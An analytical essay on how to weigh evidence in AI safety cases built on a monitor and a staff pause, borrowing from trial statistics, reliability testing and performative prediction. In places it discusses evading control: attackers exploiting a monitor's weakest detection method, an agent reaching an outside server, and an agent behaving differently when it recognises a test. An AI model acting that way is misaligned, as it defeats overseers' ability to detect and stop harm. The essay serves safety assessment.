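Coinciding mistakes are more dangerous when one monitor backs up another. Two monitors that each catch 95% of harmful actions would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent, but 5% if they missed the same actions. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Some harmful actions are probably also hard for every monitor to catch.

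### The effect of a pause and the effect of an order to pause

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients in a trial don't take their tablets. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the alternative, whatever they took. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the instructions. According to *Why intention-to-treat matters*, the first addresses what prescribing the treatment does, and the second addresses what the treatment does for patients who adhere to it. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* gives the terms "use-effectiveness" and "method-effectiveness", and notes that a patient offered a new treatment is likely to care about the effect of actually taking it.

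In the monitor example, the staff are like the patients who may or may not follow instructions:

| Question | Medical counterpart | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| What does a timely pause do? | Per-protocol effect | 98% |
| What does an order to pause after a flag do? | Intention-to-treat effect of the order | 88% of flagged harm |
| What does adopting the monitor and the order do? | Intention-to-treat effect of the whole arrangement | 84% |

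The top claim of a safety case should be based on the intention-to-treat effect, because the company can adopt the arrangement but can't ensure that every engineer will wake up, and the harm is just as bad if one doesn't. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* similarly describes intention-to-treat analysis as estimating the average impact of *offering* an intervention.

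Testing C5, the claim that a timely pause avoids harm, requires the per-protocol effect. Managers also need this figure to decide whether to change the rota or the pause control. It is also easier to apply elsewhere. A company whose staff respond to half the flags can multiply 98% by its response rate to predict that the order will prevent 49% of flagged harm, if the pause control works equally well there.

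Leaving out everyone who broke the protocol is a poor way to estimate a per-protocol effect. *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments* defines the effect as what researchers would have observed if *all* the patients had followed the protocol, and those who did follow it may be unusual. Suppose that pausing an agent after a flag does nothing, and harm follows 500 of 1,000 flags with or without a rule requiring the pause. Under the rule, staff pause after 900 flags and miss the other 100, which come at night, when the agent does riskier work. Harm follows 90 of those 100 flags, so it follows 410 of the 900 pauses, or 46%. An analyst who compares this with 50% in the group without the rule will wrongly conclude that pausing has a small benefit. *Superiority and non-inferiority* reports increasing scepticism about per-protocol analyses, because they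 undermine the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

Intention-to-treat analysis can mislead in a different way when a company wants to show that a cheap monitor is no worse than an expensive one. If staff ignore most flags from either monitor, runs with each will have similar rates of harm even if one monitor is better, and the company may conclude that they are equally good. Non-adherence has the same effect in medical trials that test whether one treatment is no worse than another. A company comparing monitors should therefore report how often staff acted on each one's flags.

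An intention-to-treat result also reflects only the adherence that occurred during the trial. After two years of false alarms, staff who paused after 90% of flags while researchers were watching may pause after only 60%. The whole arrangement would then prevent 56% of the harm, even though the monitor and the pause control worked as well as before.

### What a clean record supports

Engineers often have no failures to count. If an AI system passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same limit for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can therefore rule out only risks above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

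The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 5%, which is about −3. The limit of 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure means a system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

The exact formula is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the chance of failure in each test. It gives the number of clean tests that would support each figure in the monitor example with 95% confidence:

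| Claim | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags at least 95% of harmful actions | 59 |
| Staff pause in time after at least 90% of flags | 29 |
| A timely pause prevents harm at least 98% of the time | 149 |

A company that has run 20 drills without a failure cannot yet claim with 95% confidence that its team pauses after at least 90% of flags, because its record is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. A team that pauses after exactly 90% of flags has only about a 5% chance of passing 29 drills in a row. To be likely to pass, the team has to pause after well over 90% of flags, unless the company runs a longer series that allows for some failures. The drills also have to be independent. Ten drills for each of three engineers may reveal a lot about those engineers but little about the people who will replace them.

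An author might multiply the lower limits for the three steps to get a cautious overall figure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. Multiplying them treats each step as being as bad as its tests allow, and all three are unlikely to be that bad at once.

Caution of this kind can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old pause control has passed 3,000 tests and a new one, designed to fix a known weakness, has passed 300. The limits are 0.1% and 1%, so a manager who compares them will keep the old control, mainly because it has had more tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends using all the available information to form a prior probability, then updating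 it with the test results. In this case, the manager should also consider what the engineers know about the weakness.

### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini consider how much such evidence can show when a failure would be catastrophic. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

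Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no other information about its reliability. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is then:

```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. An engineer could give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure only after seeing it run that long without failure. That would take about 114,000 years on one machine, or 114 years on a thousand.

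Finding and fixing faults does not remove the problem, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between those two points, while the estimate grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

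An engineer could start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but then the conclusion would depend mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. Such a belief needs scientific support, which they look for in the record of the development method, models of the system's parts, backups and formal proofs. They conclude that each helps, and that combining them helps more, but not enough to justify claims of ultra-high reliability for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such levels are hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

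If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The formula also applies roughly to promises. A company that has kept a commitment the one time it mattered gets 2/3, and one that has kept it ten times gets 11/12. A reviewer who knows the company well can reasonably depart from these figures, but needs a lot of other evidence to reach 99.9%.

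The argument also assumes that the tests are statistically representative of real use. That assumption is safer for a program that controls an engine than for a capable AI agent, which might behave differently if it recognises a test. In that case, even a billion test hours without a failure would be little evidence of how the agent behaves at other times.

### Forecasts whose condition never arises

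Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A conditional forecast can be scored only when its condition is met. Otherwise it is usually void, like a bet on a horse that doesn't run. In the hypothetical year with 40 flags, staff paused the run in time after 12 and ignored the other 28, and no harm followed any of the 40. A forecast that harm is 2% likely if staff pause is scored only on those 12 cases. If the other 28 counted as successes, a forecaster could build an excellent record by making predictions about conditions that never arise.

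The forecast that staff *will* pause has no such condition beyond the flag itself, so all 40 cases count. An author who said 90% each time gets a very bad score:

| Forecast | Cases scored | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "If staff pause in time, harm is 2% likely" | 12 | 0.0004 |
| "After a flag, staff are 90% likely to pause in time" | 40 | 0.57 |

A single score for the whole safety claim would hide this difference. The score for the conditional forecast is also weak evidence of skill, because 12 cases are too few to distinguish well between forecasters. If harm had followed one of the 12 pauses, someone who said 2% would have scored 0.08 and someone who said 20% would have scored 0.09. If harm had followed two, the person who said 20% would have scored better, with 0.14 against 0.16.

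When people choose whether a forecast's condition is met, they also choose which forecasts get scored. Suppose an adviser says that harm is 2% likely if staff pause a certain run and 60% likely if they don't. Staff pause the run, so nobody tests the 60% forecast, and an adviser who wants more pauses can exaggerate it without risking a worse score. Even if the adviser is honest, the score can mislead, because it measures how often harm follows the pauses staff chose to make. That may differ from how often harm would follow if pauses were imposed regardless of staff's judgment.

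A company can deal with both problems by choosing some cases at random. On a sealed test system, it could pause a random half of the flagged runs and let the others continue. The adviser would then get a score for each forecast, and neither score would depend on which runs looked worrying to staff. If a commitment applies only to a rare and dangerous capability, the company can rehearse it, but can't score the forecast about the real event until that event occurs.

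### Putting a number on confidence

A claim such as "staff pause in time after at least 90% of flags" contains a percentage, but a reviewer also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain this with a weather forecaster who says it will be sunny tomorrow and has been right 95% of the time when saying so. That 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from any probability in the forecast itself.

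They apply a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of the cyberattack template for AI. The safety case's author first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the one below. Critics then look for defeaters, and the author resolves these or records them as remaining doubts that somebody has to assess and accept. Nobody calculates probabilities until this is done.

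Their example resembles that of the monitor and the pause. The claim is that the developer will take at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI offline. It depends on three smaller claims: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within the next five, and that they take the system offline within one more. A side-claim is that there is no delay between these steps. One defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the emergency protocol under pressure, which would mean the successful tests of the protocol were unrepresentative.

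The calculation needs seven probabilities. Three are for the smaller claims given their evidence, three are for whether that evidence is appropriate, and one is for the side-claim about delays. There are two ways to combine them:

```
Product:         multiply all seven
Sum of doubts:   1 − (total of the seven doubts)

Illustrative values:  0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8
Product:              ≈ 0.17
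Sum of doubts:        1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which counts as 0
```

An author would need about 99.3% for each of the seven claims to reach 95% overall by either method. A full safety case contains many more claims, and Barrett and colleagues think that 95% may easily be too low for serious risks.

They point out that the claims aren't independent, because the same budget and the same people may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives a lower limit on the probability that every claim holds, however the failures are related, and the limit is exact when no two failures occur together. For the three steps of the monitor and the pause, the limit is 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.83, only slightly below the product. An author who has reliable averages but doesn't know how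 the failures are related can therefore use 0.83.

Both methods are unfair to careful authors, because every claim they add that carries any doubt lowers the total. An author who states an awkward assumption gets a lower total than one who leaves it out. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues worry that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

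They also report doubts from other safety engineers. An earlier study by Graydon and Holloway found that methods of this kind sometimes gave implausible results and needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Of 19 practitioners interviewed, one had a positive opinion of quantitative methods and 13 had negative ones. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help.

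In the example, resolving the doubt about how quickly monitoring detects attacks would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the doubt about the emergency protocol would raise it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining this gain with the chance that the doubt is justified and the effort needed to investigate it. If the doubt is about a plan, the company can change the plan as well as investigate it. For example, it can investigate whether staff would follow the protocol under pressure, and it can also give the person on duty authority to shut the system down without asking anyone.

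To estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, with language models as the experts. Other people can then repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. But repeating it may produce the same wrong estimates, and the models can't account for what happened on a particular night shift unless someone gives them the records. Barrett and colleagues recommend the overall process because looking for doubts improves a safety case, but they leave open whether anyone can reach the very high confidence that catastrophic risks require.

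### Warnings that seem false

The claims discussed so far do not affect the events they describe. Safety cases and warnings can, because people who read them may act differently as a result.

Suppose a red team warns that 30% of an agent's runs will reach an outside server within a month. The company blocks the server, and no run reaches it. The forecast applied only if access stayed open, a condition the red team left unstated. Because the company blocked access, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right. The red team should write the condition down, because managers who judge the team by how often its warnings come true will otherwise penalise it for the ones that did the most good.

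A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts, while the better-known self-fulfilling prophecy brings it about. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's definition, in which a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and prompts behaviour that makes it true. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* uses a broader definition that includes cases where the outcome would have been the same anyway. If doctors expect a patient to die and withdraw treatment, the death seems to confirm their judgment even if treatment would have saved the patient. If treatment would not have helped, the doctors were right, but they still can't learn that from the death.

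Published assurances can be self-defeating too. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts to hijack an agent by common methods and 59% by an obscure one, which made up a tenth of the test cases. The overall rate is 95%. If the company publishes the details, attackers who read them switch to the obscure method, and the rate falls to 59%, even though the monitor hasn't changed and the 95% figure was correct. If the company publishes only the overall figure, some attackers may give up, and the assurance will make the system safer than the tests implied. A public safety case may therefore need to omit details that reviewers should see, and to forecast the detection rate against attackers who know the monitor's weakest point.

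### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a mathematical account of "performative" predictions, which influence their own outcomes. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, or just for a number that somebody publishes. D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes when people act on θ. In ordinary statistics, the distribution stays the same whatever the model says. Here it changes with θ, so the expected error, or performative risk, depends on θ in two places:

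```
PR(θ) = average of loss(outcome; θ), with outcomes drawn from D(θ)
```

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes that it produces itself. Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the outcomes produced under the old one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if:

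```
ε < γ / β
```

In this condition, ε limits how far the outcomes shift when θ changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope changes as θ or the outcome changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a change in the forecast must shift outcomes by less than the change itself.

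Suppose a safety case states what share of flags staff will answer in time, and engineers relax when they read a high figure. Each quarter, the author replaces the figure with the latest observed rate. If the engineers react weakly, the observed rate is 99% minus 0.3 times the published figure. If they react strongly, it is 160% minus 1.2 times the published figure.

| Published in quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
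|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reaction (ε = 0.3) | 90% | 72% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Strong reaction (ε = 1.2) | 75% | 70% | 76% | 69% | 77% |

The author reaches a figure that remains true after people read it if the reaction is the weak one, but the figure swings further each time with the strong one. Some reactions have no stable point. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

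A stable forecast may still describe a bad situation. If the company needs staff to answer 90% of flags, an accurate forecast of 76% is a reason to change the rota. A stable forecast also doesn't necessarily have the smallest expected error. In another of the paper's examples, a forecast slightly biases a coin toward the predicted outcome. With suitable numbers, the stable forecast is 72% heads, which matches the true chance. But a forecaster can reduce the expected error a little by predicting 75%, which raises the true chance to 72.5% and makes the coin easier to predict. A forecaster paid for accuracy therefore has a reason to make events more predictable, whether or not that makes them safer.

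Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* that the theory doesn't consider the case where nobody deploys a model. It therefore can't show whether staff would have responded better if the company had published no figure. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the theory also relies on assumptions about how smoothly people's behaviour changes instead of on what they want. Those assumptions may suit a large group of engineers who each relax slightly. But if attackers all switch methods when they learn of a weakness, their behaviour changes in one jump, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

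### Accurate predictions that do harm

If forecasts affect decisions, a company can't judge them by accuracy alone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good predicted outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

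With invented survival rates, the result looks like this:

| Tumour | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% survive | 60% survive |
| Fast-growing | 40% survive | 20% survive |

The model ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as less likely to survive, and after the change the survival gap between them and other patients has doubled. The model therefore scores better on the usual measure of how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't. The hospital could take this as evidence of success, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now die.

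The error can persist for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10% from ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the technology improves enough to save some of them, doctors who follow the model won't find out, because those patients never receive it. A company that investigates only the flags its monitor rates as serious may likewise never discover the harm behind the other flags, and its records will then seem to confirm the monitor's ratings.

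The reverse can also happen. If a hospital gives extra treatment to patients at high risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, fewer of them have one, and the model that identified them appears to get worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital could withdraw a useful model for this reason. They also prove that if a model's probabilities match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, then using it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Similarly, if a company predicts harm in 10% of runs, installs a safeguard in response, and still sees harm in 10%, the forecast was accurate and the safeguard probably did nothing.

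The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case where the model divides patients into two groups and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Their warning about accuracy doesn't depend on those details, because an accuracy score doesn't measure what people do with the predictions. They recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compares how all their patients fare. An AI company could test a monitor's risk ratings the same way, by showing them to some randomly chosen on-call teams and hiding them from the rest. The difference in harm between the two groups of teams would be the intention-to-treat effect of showing the ratings, which includes any harm from flags that staff ignored because of them.
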